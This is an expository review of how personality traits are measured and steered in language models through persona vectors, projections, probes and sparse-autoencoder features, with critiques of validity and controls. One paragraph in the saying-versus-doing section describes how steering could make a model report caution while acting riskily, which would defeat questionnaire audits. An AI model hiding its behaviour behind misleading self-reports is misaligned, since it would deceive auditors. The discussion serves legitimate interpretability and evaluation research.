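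None of these experiments tested a keeper's rating, but an experiment on serotonin could. *The effects of 5-hydroxytryptophan on attention and central serotonin neurochemistry* reports that a diet high in tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, made vervet monkeys less aggressive and more sociable. The diet also raised their dominance status, which could have changed how they behaved. Researchers could give such a diet to a randomly chosen half of a colony for several months. Keepers who did not know which animals were on the diet would rate all of them before and after. If the treated animals' ratings for aggressiveness fell, with no similar change in unrelated traits, that would be causal evidence of the kind Borsboom and colleagues ask for.

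## How is a trait direction found in a language model, and what does it track?

Researchers have to anaesthetise a chimpanzee to scan its brain, but anyone who has a language model's parameters can record every activation, repeat a run thousands of times and change the activations directly. Computing a trait direction from the activations is easy, but showing that the direction has anything to do with the trait is much harder.

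### Computing a persona vector

The usual method produces a persona vector, a kind of trait direction that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used the method to predict how chatbots designed by ordinary users would behave. It covered eight traits, including empathy, formality and toxicity, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with published parameters.

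For each trait, a second model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of system prompts (instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message). One pair for empathy consisted of an instruction to show compassion and genuine care and an instruction to stay detached and attend only to facts. Haiku also wrote 40 questions meant to bring out the trait, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under each of the ten prompts, giving 400 responses per trait.

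A model doesn't always do what its prompt asks, so a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, acted as a judge and scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the empathetic prompts if they scored above 50, and responses to the detached prompts if they scored below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response, and then over all the responses in each set. At any one layer, the persona vector is

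v = h₊ − h₋,

where h₊ is the average activation of the responses that express the trait and h₋ is the average for those that express its opposite.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. Two agreeable responses have activations of (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two disagreeable ones have (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so v = (3, 4). Subtracting removes what the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions, but keeps every difference between them. If the agreeable responses are also more cheerful, v will point partly towards cheerfulness.

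The vector also depends on the judge that scores the responses. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 385 pairs of opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable, in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They used a stricter filter, keeping only responses that the judge scored below 30 or above 70. Four people then read 100 responses without knowing which trait the prompt had asked for. Of the responses that passed the filter, they rated 79 per cent as expressing the intended trait, 15 per cent as unclear and 6 per cent as expressing the opposite.

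Random mistakes of this kind do little harm. If unclear responses lie halfway between the two averages, the vector keeps its direction and shrinks to 79 − 6 = 73 per cent of its proper length. A systematic mistake is worse because it changes the vector's direction. A judge that confuses politeness with agreeableness will accept polite responses and reject blunt but kind ones, so the vector will point partly towards politeness.

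### Projection and steering

To read a trait from a new piece of text, researchers project its activation a onto the persona vector:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖.

In the example, v has length ‖v‖ = 5, so a new response with activation (4, 2) has a projection of (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 4. The projection averages 1.2 for disagreeable responses and 6.2 for agreeable ones, so the new response is 56 per cent of the way from the disagreeable average to the agreeable one.

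Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it is writing:

h → h + αv.

α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. With α = 0.5, the activation (4, 2) becomes (5.5, 4) and its projection rises from 4 to 6.5. The projection always rises by α‖v‖, even if v has nothing to do with agreeableness, so steering provides evidence about a trait only through the text the model then produces.

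Researchers also have to choose a layer, usually by trying several. Layer 20 worked best for both Karny's and Geng's teams, though in different models, and no layer is best in all cases. A researcher who tries many layers and reports only the best one may be reporting a chance result, just like someone who tests five hormones and reports only the significant one.

### Trait levels written into a prompt

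Karny and colleagues tested their vectors on 25 new system prompts for each trait. Haiku wrote five prompts for each of five trait levels. For empathy, these ranged from an assistant that would express it at level 1 to one that would express it at level 5. The team recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model replied, and used regression to relate the activation's projection onto the trait vector to the level.

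The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the projections (an R² of 0.73 to 0.90) for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for encouragement and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and 34% for hallucination (making things up). An R² of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95, far above any correlation between an animal's rating and its hormones or brain.

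The comparison favors the language model, though, because the prompts state more or less openly how empathetic the assistant should be, and Haiku wrote both these prompts and the ones used to compute the vector. The result shows that the projection tracks how empathetic the assistant is told to be, at least when Haiku words the instruction. It doesn't show that the assistant would then behave empathetically.

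The team also used these 25 prompts to choose the layer, picking the one with the highest average R² across traits. This probably matters little. Even if the team had chosen separately for each trait from 26 independent layers, an R² of about 0.35 would have been significant at the 5 per cent level. Seven of the eight traits are well above that threshold, and hallucination is just below it. The actual threshold is lower, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and the team chose one layer for all the traits.

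Shorter prompts had larger projections than longer ones with the same meaning, and only complete, properly punctuated sentences gave stable results. So the projection depends partly on things other than the trait, much as a cortisol reading depends on the time of day.

This matters for the main experiment, which treated the projections as the correct answer. In it, 80 people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the projections for 11 of the 15 trait labels that the team could analyse, and Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But someone who predicted a warm chatbot could have been right about its replies and wrong only about its projection.

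### Are projections steadier than questionnaires?

A model's score on a questionnaire can change a lot when a researcher merely rewords the questions. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose measuring the model's position along a persona vector instead. They collect responses under three prompts: one that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. A judge scores the first two sets, and the averages, s₊ and s₋, serve as the two ends of a scale. The activations then determine where the neutral responses belong on it:

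c = (h₀ − h₋) · v / (v · v),

score = s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋).

Here h₀ is the average activation under the neutral prompt, and the method limits c to values between 0 and 1. If h₀ were (4, 2) in the two-dimensional example, c would be 14 / 25 = 0.56. If the judged scores were 10 at c = 0 and 90 at c = 1, the model's agreeableness score would be 10 + 0.56 × 80, or about 55.

Ma and colleagues tried this method alongside two self-report questionnaires and a judge's scores for open-ended answers, each with ten sets of prompts. The table gives the averages and standard deviations across the ten sets for extraversion in two models.

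| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item self-report | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| 120-item self-report | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
| Judged open-ended answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Position along the persona vector | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

The persona vector gave the smallest standard deviation for every trait, although the difference was sometimes trivial (0.68 against 0.69 for agreeableness in Qwen). The comparison is also slightly uneven, because in the version of the test that varied the questions, the self-report items changed only in wording, while the other two methods used different questions about the same trait.

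A steady score can be uninformative. A method that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly steady but have zero reliability. Ma and colleagues tested three models, far too few to estimate reliability. The methods also give different answers about whether Llama or Qwen is more extraverted. Llama scored 7 to 10 points higher on three of them, but almost 20 points lower when the judge scored open-ended answers.

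Qwen's judged extraversion score varied so much between sets of prompts that instability could explain the disagreement about that trait, but Llama's neuroticism scores were stable and still differed. The judge gave Llama's open-ended answers an average of 12, with a standard deviation of 3, while the persona vector gave an average of 32, with a standard deviation of 1. Both methods used the same judge model, so the difference probably comes from placing neutral responses on a straight line between the two ends of the trait. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on that line, and claim only that their scores vary less, not that they are correctly calibrated.

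### Turning a trait up and down

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how steering a model changes its personality scores. They computed ten persona vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and steered a model at strengths from −1 to 2. They then adapted a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o turned each item into a situation, the steered model responded to it, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the response from 1 to 5. The scores are therefore an observer's ratings of what the model wrote, not self-reports.

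For most traits, the scores rose almost in proportion to the steering strength, with correlations above 0.9. This evidence differs from the projections of prompts because the researchers changed the internal measure and the rating followed, as the causal account of validity requires. However, the judge model that gave the scores had also helped to select the responses used to compute the vectors. Feng and colleagues also compared the judge model's scores with those of other judge models and human experts.

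A few averages that all rise can easily give a correlation above 0.9, even if the relationship is not very regular. In another test, the judge scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the steered responses expressed each trait.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
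| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The scores for "nervous" rise by 6 points, then 33, then 51, so they follow a curve even though their correlation with α is 0.95. A straight line from the first score to the last would predict 37 for the unsteered model, but the judge gave it 13. This may be why Llama scored so high on neuroticism with the method that interpolates between two ends. If the trait hardly shows until the activation is far along the vector, a straight line will overestimate it in a model that is usually calm.

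The table also shows how much the effect of steering depends on the model's starting score. The unsteered model already scored 93.5 for dependability, so there was almost no room for an increase. Self-interest had plenty of room to rise, but even the strongest steering brought it to only 21. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training.

The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" also pointed in partly similar directions, perhaps because text about anxious people often describes them as inattentive. A researcher who steers a model towards nervousness and measures only its nervousness won't notice if it also becomes careless. The test covered only what the model wrote about imagined situations, so it doesn't show whether steering changes the model's actual choices, such as whether to take risks.

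### What two models do by default

In July 2026, Zeng, Emami and Choi published *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the broadest survey of persona vectors so far. It covers 53 traits in two models with published weights, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model's ordinary responses already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and strong steering added no more than 10 points.

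All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Most of the eight traits of a good primary-school teacher, including patience and gentleness, were also natural in both. Only 3 of 19 general traits were natural in Qwen3-8B, and 7 were in gpt-oss-20b.

Of 17 clinician traits, the same six were natural in both models: empathy, trustworthiness, emotional containment, epistemic humility, recognising when the relationship with a patient has gone wrong, and repairing it. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 traits desirable and ten undesirable. The seven were the six natural traits and an exploratory approach, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. The models' defaults therefore matched the psychologist's judgement on 16 of the 17 traits.

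Chance is a poor explanation, because six traits drawn at random from the 17 would all be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,800 draws. But the result is only weak evidence about persona vectors, because whether a trait counts as natural depends almost entirely on the model's unsteered score. Zeng and colleagues could predict their labels mainly from that score, without steering, for 49 of 53 traits in one model and 46 of 52 in the other. So the match is between a psychologist's opinion of trait descriptions and a judge model's ratings of ordinary responses.

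The judge could have produced some of this match. It was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study, so it scored its own responses as well as Qwen's. If it tends to rate any sensible answer highly for empathy, humility and trustworthiness, those scores will rise together, just as raters of apes may agree because they share beliefs about which traits go together. Zeng and colleagues note that ruling out this bias would require an independent judge. They also caution that the desirability judgements came from only one psychologist.

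### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in its brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. The chimpanzee maps for extraversion were also uncorrected.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of AI models has the same problem, and that it is harder to fix there. Many of the field's methods give plausible results even on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. For example, a sparse autoencoder automatically learns many directions, only a few of which are active for any piece of text. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find directions that seem meaningful in untrained networks.

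The paper demonstrates the problem with BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For every layer, it trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a sentence is positive or negative. It then does the same with 100 copies of BERT whose parameters are random. If B is the number of untrained copies and m of them do at least as well as the trained model, then

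p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Sentiment probes on the trained BERT model did not do significantly better than probes on the untrained copies at any layer, although the difference tended to grow in the later layers. The probes on the trained model did do much better than guessing at every layer, which by the usual standard would show that BERT represents sentiment throughout.

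A sentence containing "wonderful" produces different activations from one containing "dreadful" even in an untrained network, because the words themselves are different. Random layers scramble these activations without erasing the difference, and the probe learns to detect it. The probe's success therefore shows that the information is in the text, but not that the model has done anything with it.

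Some findings remain after comparison with an untrained network. When the paper used probes to identify parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained BERT did better than the untrained copies. It also used probes on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers the model assigns to words before the first layer already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model was clearly better by the end.

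The same test would be useful for trait directions. An untrained network can't write an agreeable response, but researchers could give it a trained model's responses, compute a direction in the usual way and see how well it separates new agreeable responses from disagreeable ones. The direction would probably do better than guessing, since kind and unkind people use different words. Only the trained model's advantage over the untrained one would be evidence that training had produced some representation of agreeableness. This comparison matters most for Karny's graded prompts, because a prompt for a very empathetic assistant is likely to contain words such as "compassion".

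### What chance looks like in 3,584 dimensions

Steering needs a different control, because an untrained network writes gibberish whether or not anyone steers it. The simplest is to add a vector of the same length as the persona vector but in a random direction. Any large change to the activations may make a model's writing odd, and a judge may score odd writing as careless or nervous. If random vectors raise the "careless" score as much as the persona vector does, the persona vector has no special connection with carelessness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran neither this control nor one with shuffled labels. Some of the gains they report from steering may therefore not be specific to the trait, but their findings about defaults don't depend on steering.

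Researchers also need to know how similar two directions would be by chance. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Geng's model has 3,584 dimensions. If we take one random direction as the first axis and scale a second random direction to length one, the cosine is the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of all its coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/3,584. The cosine therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(1/3,584), or about 0.017.

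By this standard, a cosine of 0.10 is overwhelming evidence that two directions are related. Geng and colleagues' 385 directions form 73,920 pairs, and if the directions were all random, the largest cosine would be about 0.07.

But this standard is much too easy, because real activations aren't spread evenly over all the dimensions. If they vary mostly along a few axes, then differences between them will also lie mostly along those axes, and any two of these differences may be quite similar. Geng and colleagues found that just two axes accounted for 59 per cent of the variation among their trait directions, one mostly about intellectual competence and the other about social warmth. (The relations among the traits also resembled those in people's impressions of fictional characters.)

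They summarise the unevenness with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one axis. The ratio would be 3,584 if the directions varied equally along every axis, and 1 if they varied along only one. Geng and colleagues obtained 5.16. The directions are therefore spread out roughly as if they had five dimensions, and the standard deviation of the cosine between two directions drawn at random from such a spread is about 1/√5.16, or 0.44. That is 26 times the figure for evenly spread directions. A cosine of 0.40 between the directions for "optimistic" and "agreeable" might only mean that both are pleasant.

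This stricter figure is appropriate for testing whether two directions have more in common than general warmth or competence. It isn't always the right one, because some of the unevenness comes from real relations among the traits.

Because a model's activations vary much more along some axes than others, a random vector is also a weak control for steering. Most of its length lies along axes where activations hardly vary, so it may have little effect on the output for that reason alone. A better control would split the same responses into two random sets, subtract one set's average activation from the other's, and scale the difference to the length of the persona vector. Another trait's persona vector would be better still. If steering with the optimism vector raises the agreeableness score as much as steering with the agreeableness vector does, there is no reason to name either vector after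 a single trait.

Projections onto a trait direction also need to be compared with projections onto random directions. A random direction will often track the level of empathy if the activations vary mostly along one axis and empathetic prompts lie towards one end of it. R² can then exceed the average of about 0.04 expected from 25 prompts with no real relation. Karny's R² of up to 0.90 would be more informative alongside the values for a few hundred random directions, which take very little computing.

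The best evidence that a direction is specific to its trait comes from Geng and colleagues' analysis of the responses themselves. They prompted the model to play fictional characters known for a trait, with five characters for each end of a scale, and computed a direction from each pair of characters, one from either end. Directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595 (almost identical to the cosine here), compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. The 0.003 figure makes unrelated traits look more distinct than they are, because the choice of which end of a scale comes first is arbitrary, so positive and negative values cancel out. But when the team shuffled the trait labels 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a similarity within traits as high as the real one.

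If we treat the five pairs of characters as five raters, the formula for averaging raters gives the average direction a reliability of about 0.88. That is higher than the reliability of most keepers' ratings, but here too some of the agreement may come from a shared bias. All five pairs responded to the same scenarios, and for each trait the prompts used the same trait words, such as "cunning". The activations of a response can carry information from the prompt, so the directions may agree partly because of these shared words. Researchers could test this by running the model on the finished responses without the original prompts and recomputing the directions.

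## Does steering a trait direction change what a model does or only what it says about itself?

A keeper who rates a chimpanzee as bold is describing how it behaves. If chimpanzees could fill in questionnaires, a hormone that changed their answers but not their behaviour would not help check the keeper's rating. Steering a language model can likewise change what it says about itself without changing what it does. A direction with only that effect might support a score based on self-report, but it can't support an observer's rating of the model's behaviour.

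*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that steering moved a model's answers on a forced-choice questionnaire steadily from one end of a trait to the other. But half of the ten items came from the questionnaire used to derive the steering vectors, and the effect disappeared when the prompt also described a character for the model to play. The evidence is also limited to self-report, so it doesn't show whether the steered model would act differently.

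### Two gambling tasks and two questionnaires

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both self-report and behaviour under the same steering. They studied risk-taking in Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, all chat models with published parameters.

For behaviour, they used two tasks from research on people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model sees 32 face-down cards and is told how many of them are loss cards. Each safe card earns points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model states how many cards, k, it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it states how many times it would pump up a balloon that earns money with each pump but loses all of it if it bursts. The score for the card task is

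log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The balloon score is similar.

The team measured self-report with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 30-item questionnaire about risky activities, such as betting a day's income on a horse race. The Big Five items never mention risk. The team combined the answers to them into a risk profile, because people who take more risks tend to score high on extraversion and openness and low on the other three traits.

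Kocielnik and colleagues built steering directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- Task instructions (two methods), such as "Flip as many cards as possible" against an instruction to flip very few.
- The model's own choices (two methods), which compare its activations on rounds where it would turn many cards with those where it would turn few.
- Descriptions of a risk-taking person (three methods), such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure".
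- Big Five descriptions (two methods), which combine the five traits into the same risk profile.

They steered each model towards risk, then away from it by the same amount, and took the difference as the direction's effect. They did the same with eight random directions per model and expressed every effect in standard deviations of the random effects. A direction beat the control if its effect had the intended sign and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. A random direction should do that in only about one in 200 comparisons.

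### Trait descriptions changed the questionnaires but not the gambling

Five methods based on descriptions of people, each tested on four models and two tasks, gave 40 behavioural comparisons. The directions beat the control in none of them, but the same directions beat it in 31 of 40 comparisons on the two questionnaires.

| Source of the direction | Behavioural comparisons that beat the control | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
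|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five descriptions | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |

The behavioural effects of 0.4 and 0.7 are smaller than the ordinary scatter among random directions. Random directions are a weak control for steering, so the 31 successes on the questionnaires are a little less impressive, and the complete failure to beat them on behaviour is more striking.

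Weak steering doesn't seem to explain the failure. Even at eight times the original strength, the average behavioural effect of the trait descriptions never exceeded 1.3. In a few cases, steering had the opposite effect, and Qwen became more cautious with its cards.

The team also gave the models the same texts as ordinary prompts, which moved their answers about 11 times as much as steering at the original strength. Behaviour accounted for a median of 15 per cent of a text's combined effect on behaviour and self-report for trait descriptions, and 51 per cent for task instructions. So telling a model that it loves thrills affects its gambling somewhat, but its self-description far more. Even at the highest strength, steering along the thrill-seeking direction had only 7 per cent of the prompt's effect on behaviour, so the experiment can't show what a direction as powerful as the prompt would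 do.

The balloon task is the weaker of the two behavioural tests because the models rarely answered it with a bare number. Valid answers received only about 4 per cent of the probability, compared with 98 per cent in the card task. But half of the 40 comparisons use the card task, and the trait descriptions failed in all of those too.

A better objection is that the gambling tasks may not measure a general willingness to take risks. In a large study of people that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, while gambling tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. If the tasks measure risk-taking poorly in people, a direction could represent willingness to take risks in a model and still not change how many cards it turns. The models also only state a number in a single answer, and nothing happens to them afterward.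 The experiment therefore compares what a model reports about itself with how it answers a decision problem, not with how it acts.

### Directions from the model's own choices

By contrast, the directions based on a model's own choices beat the control in all 16 behavioural comparisons but had little effect on self-report. They kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the team tried them on the other gambling task.

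With one of these methods, the direction from the card task changed the card score by 0.85. For an otherwise undecided model, this would move the chance of turning more than half the cards from 40 to 60 per cent. The same direction changed the balloon score by only 0.12, equivalent to a move from 48.5 to 51.5 per cent. The direction from the balloon task changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03.

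If these directions represented a taste for risk, they should have worked on both tasks. The way the team computed them suggests another explanation. In the first method, the model considered 32 rounds with different numbers of loss cards and different gains and penalties. The team ranked the rounds by how many cards the model was likely to turn, and subtracted the average activation of the lower 16 from that of the upper 16. A sensible player turns more cards when there are fewer loss cards, so the direction may partly represent a favourable round. Adding it could make every round look safer to the model without making the model any more willing to take risks. (A timid monkey will also approach a snake that it takes for a rope.)

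Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, report better transfer. They had Gemma-2-9B choose between pairs of gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the preferred gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other. They inferred the model's preferences from the gambles it kept most often over 3,000 choices, then used regression to find a direction in the model's activations that predicted those preferences.

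Steering along this direction changed the model's choices between new options, such as a guaranteed $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. A direction based on words associated with risk and safety had little effect on these choices. In this task, the model picks option A or B instead of stating a number. The result fits Kocielnik's finding that verbal descriptions of risk-taking do not affect behaviour.

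Zhu and colleagues also report that their direction changed how risky the model considered real events such as cheating in an exam. But they used the layer that worked best for each test, layer 39 for the gambles and layer 8 for the ratings. In the four models that Kocielnik and colleagues studied, most directions had almost nothing in common with their counterparts eight layers away. If Gemma is similar, the same method produced nearly unrelated vectors for the two tests. The results would then show that the method works on more than one task, but not that one direction controls both.

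### "Flip as many cards as possible"

Only the task instructions changed both behaviour and self-report in Kocielnik's experiment. They outperformed the control in 11 of 16 behavioural comparisons and 24 of 32 self-report comparisons. Steering may simply be making the model give a large number, rather than changing a shared disposition towards risk, because an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to give a large number.

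The team tested this explanation with twelve directions for surface cues. One came from the contrast between "Always turn over many cards" and the same instruction with "few", another from a general instruction to choose large numbers, and others from the format of questionnaires or from agreement with their items. If q is a surface direction of length one, removing it from a steering vector v gives

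v′ = v − (v · q)q.

For example, if v = (3, 4) and q = (1, 0), then v′ = (0, 4), which has no component in the direction of the surface cue. If there are several cues, the procedure first converts them into directions at right angles to one another, then removes each in turn.

After the team removed all twelve, the task instructions kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour (95 per cent interval 18 to 47 per cent), or 14 per cent if the results are averaged another way. What remained did no better than the control at any strength. Removing the quantity cues caused most of the drop, while removing the questionnaire format made no difference. The instructions kept about 60 per cent of their effect on self-report, and the directions based on the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect on behaviour.

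The "many cards" direction involved no mention of risk, but it increased apparent risk-taking more than the full instruction to take maximum risks did, changing the card score by 2.9 compared with 1.9. Cues about large numbers also moved the Big Five risk profile about as much as some trait descriptions did, so even success on a questionnaire may be weak evidence about the named trait.

However, the procedure may remove too much. Taking a risk in the card task means turning many cards, so a direction for risk-taking should overlap with one for turning many cards, and removing the overlap could remove part of the real effect. A task in which the riskier choice was the smaller number would separate the two explanations, since the steered model would choose smaller numbers if it were responding to risk and larger ones if it were responding to quantity.

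### Separate directions for saying and doing

Kocielnik and colleagues also found that the directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. Even a small overlap may matter, though, since removing 5 per cent of the length of a task-instruction vector reduced its effect on behaviour by 59 per cent. So the team took the directions derived from the models' own choices and removed any component along the directions that changed self-report. What remained kept 92 per cent of the original effect on behaviour, so the two kinds of direction work largely independently.

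Part of the separation may come from where the team measured the activations. For the models' own choices, it measured them just before the models answered the gambling task, but for most of the trait descriptions, it measured them alongside neutral text. Directions from such different contexts might differ for reasons unrelated to the difference between saying and doing. This can't fully explain the gap between self-report and behaviour, because prompting involves no such measurement and produced much the same ranking of the methods (a rank correlation of 0.62).

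In the last experiment, the team combined a direction B that changed behaviour with a direction S that changed self-report:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS,

rescaled to a standard length. Here β is the weight on self-report, from 0.3 to 0.7, and s is either 1 or −1. With s = 1, both parts push towards risk. With s = −1, the self-report part pushes towards caution.

With s = −1, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With s = 1, they moved together in 91 per cent. If one disposition controlled both, B and S would be the same direction, and the combination with s = −1 would be (1 − 2β)B. That would push both towards risk at β = 0.3 and both towards caution at β = 0.7, so they would never move in opposite directions.

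These percentages count only the direction of each change, however small. They also leave out Qwen and OLMo on the risky-activities questionnaire, where the self-report directions did not work properly. Including them lowers the overall rate of disagreement from 77 to 70.5 per cent. Giving more weight to self-report produced more disagreement but weakened the effect on the card task, which at β = 0.7 was only about a fifth of what it was at β = 0.3.

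The result adds less to the scientific case than the percentages suggest, because the team had picked B and S for mainly affecting one outcome each. It matters in practice because someone with access to a model's activations could make the model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more. An auditor who relied on the questionnaire would then be worse off than one who had never given it.

### Big Five features from matched situations

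Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, reach a more favourable conclusion about trait directions. They used a sparse autoencoder to search DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for directions, called features, related to each Big Five trait.

To find features for each trait, the researchers had another language model write 500 pairs of reactions per trait, with the same situation for both reactions in a pair. In one pair, set at a karaoke night with friends, the extravert picks upbeat songs and gets the others to join in, while the introvert watches and sings a few songs at leisure. A feature was a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more reactions from one side of the trait than from the other. Keeping the situation the same prevents the method from selecting features that simply represent parties.

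Zhang and colleagues then steered the model with each candidate and asked it six questions about how it would behave, such as what it would do if someone needed help. A language model and human experts judged whether the answers were coherent and changed in line with the trait. The steering test was necessary because a feature's activity alone did not predict its effect. One feature was active in 88 per cent of the conscientious reactions and 10 per cent of the careless ones, but steering with it changed almost nothing.

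The rule for keeping a feature was lenient, because a feature had to succeed on only one of the six questions. If a judge wrongly accepted 5 per cent of answers, and the mistakes were independent, about a quarter of useless features would pass. In a separate check of 723 candidates, the language model judge accepted 286 and a panel of psychologists accepted 138, but both accepted only 103. Experts also reviewed the language model judge's decisions during selection, which should have caught some of its mistakes. The questions asked the steered model how it would behave, so this stage selected features for their effect on a kind of self-report.

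The main test used one feature per trait and a separate set of situations. In each situation, a user describes a problem and asks for advice, and the model chooses between options that reflect different levels of a trait. The table gives the share of valid responses in which the model chose the option high in the trait.

| Trait | Steering away from the trait | No steering | Steering towards the trait | Valid responses when steering away / towards |
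|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.628 | 0.705 | 0.785 | 99.4% / 94.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.829 | 0.870 | 0.904 | 98.5% / 96.1% |
| Extraversion | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.661 | 97.2% / 98.5% |
| Neuroticism | 0.102 | 0.212 | 0.441 | 94.4% / 96.1% |
| Openness | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.544 | 94.7% / 95.1% |

All five scores moved in the expected direction. The changes for extraversion and neuroticism are large, but the change for openness is negligible. Even with 1,000 responses per condition, each score would have a standard error of about 0.016, so the 0.028 difference in openness between the two ends could easily be chance.

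The high rates of valid responses matter because steering can ruin a model's writing. When Zhang and colleagues steered with an ordinary difference between average activations, the neuroticism score rose to 0.929, but only 14 per cent of the responses were valid. One response repeated a line about feeling stuck in this situation more than 20 times. The ordinary method worked better than the features for agreeableness and openness, with at least 93 per cent of responses valid. It might also have done better on the other traits at another layer, since the team used it at the layers where they had found the features.

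### Do the social tasks show behaviour?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the steered model on social tasks that measure abilities such as managing anger or keeping track of details. Steering with the extraversion feature raised the model's expressive skill score from 0.447 to 0.521 and lowered its detail management score from 0.500 to 0.412. Steering with the conscientiousness feature raised its responsibility management score from 0.571 to 0.618, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.446. The team considers these changes consistent with research on human personality.

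Some of the changes rest on very few answers. Artistic skill rose from 0.462 to 0.615 to 0.769 as the team steered from introversion to extraversion, which would match 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13. The comparison with human research also depends heavily on interpretation. The neuroticism feature improved "capacity for social warmth", and the team suggests that it may have made the model's writing more emotionally expressive, but a decrease would have been at least as easy to explain.

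The extraversion and neuroticism features have identical reported scores, to four decimal places, for energy regulation, impulse regulation, conversational skill and persuasive skill, in both directions of steering. This may be a copying error. If the figures are right, two features for supposedly different traits had the same effect on four abilities, so these scores can't support naming either feature after its trait. Steering random features would have shown how often such changes occur anyway, but Zhang and colleagues compared their features only with no steering, a persona prompt and the difference between averages.

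Surface cues could also explain part of this result. The agreeableness feature was often most active on words such as "gently" and "empathy", and the extraversion feature on "energy" and "enthusiasm", so adding the extraversion feature may make the model favour options with lively wording. When Zhang and colleagues reworded all the reactions, the features still distinguished the two sides, although the neuroticism feature's advantage fell from 274 reactions to 151. This makes dependence on particular words less likely, but it doesn't rule out a general preference for emotional or cheerful language, because a good paraphrase would keep that tone.

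### Why the two experiments disagree

The most likely reason is that the experiments measured different things. In one of Zhang's tests the model advises somebody else, and in the other it answers questions about social situations that have correct answers. It doesn't take a risk or make a choice for itself in either test. A doctor can recommend exercise without taking any, and someone can know how to calm an argument without staying calm in one. Kocielnik's trait descriptions might also have changed the model's advice, but the team didn't test this.

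The source of the directions may matter too. Zhang's pairs describe specific reactions in many situations, whereas Kocielnik's trait descriptions are mostly about a kind of person. A direction derived from many situations could work more widely than one derived from a single card game. But a different language model wrote Zhang's reactions, so they describe behaviour rather than record what the steered model did. One of Kocielnik's methods also used descriptions of specific activities, such as skydiving and betting on cards, but it had no more success with the gambling tasks at the original strength.

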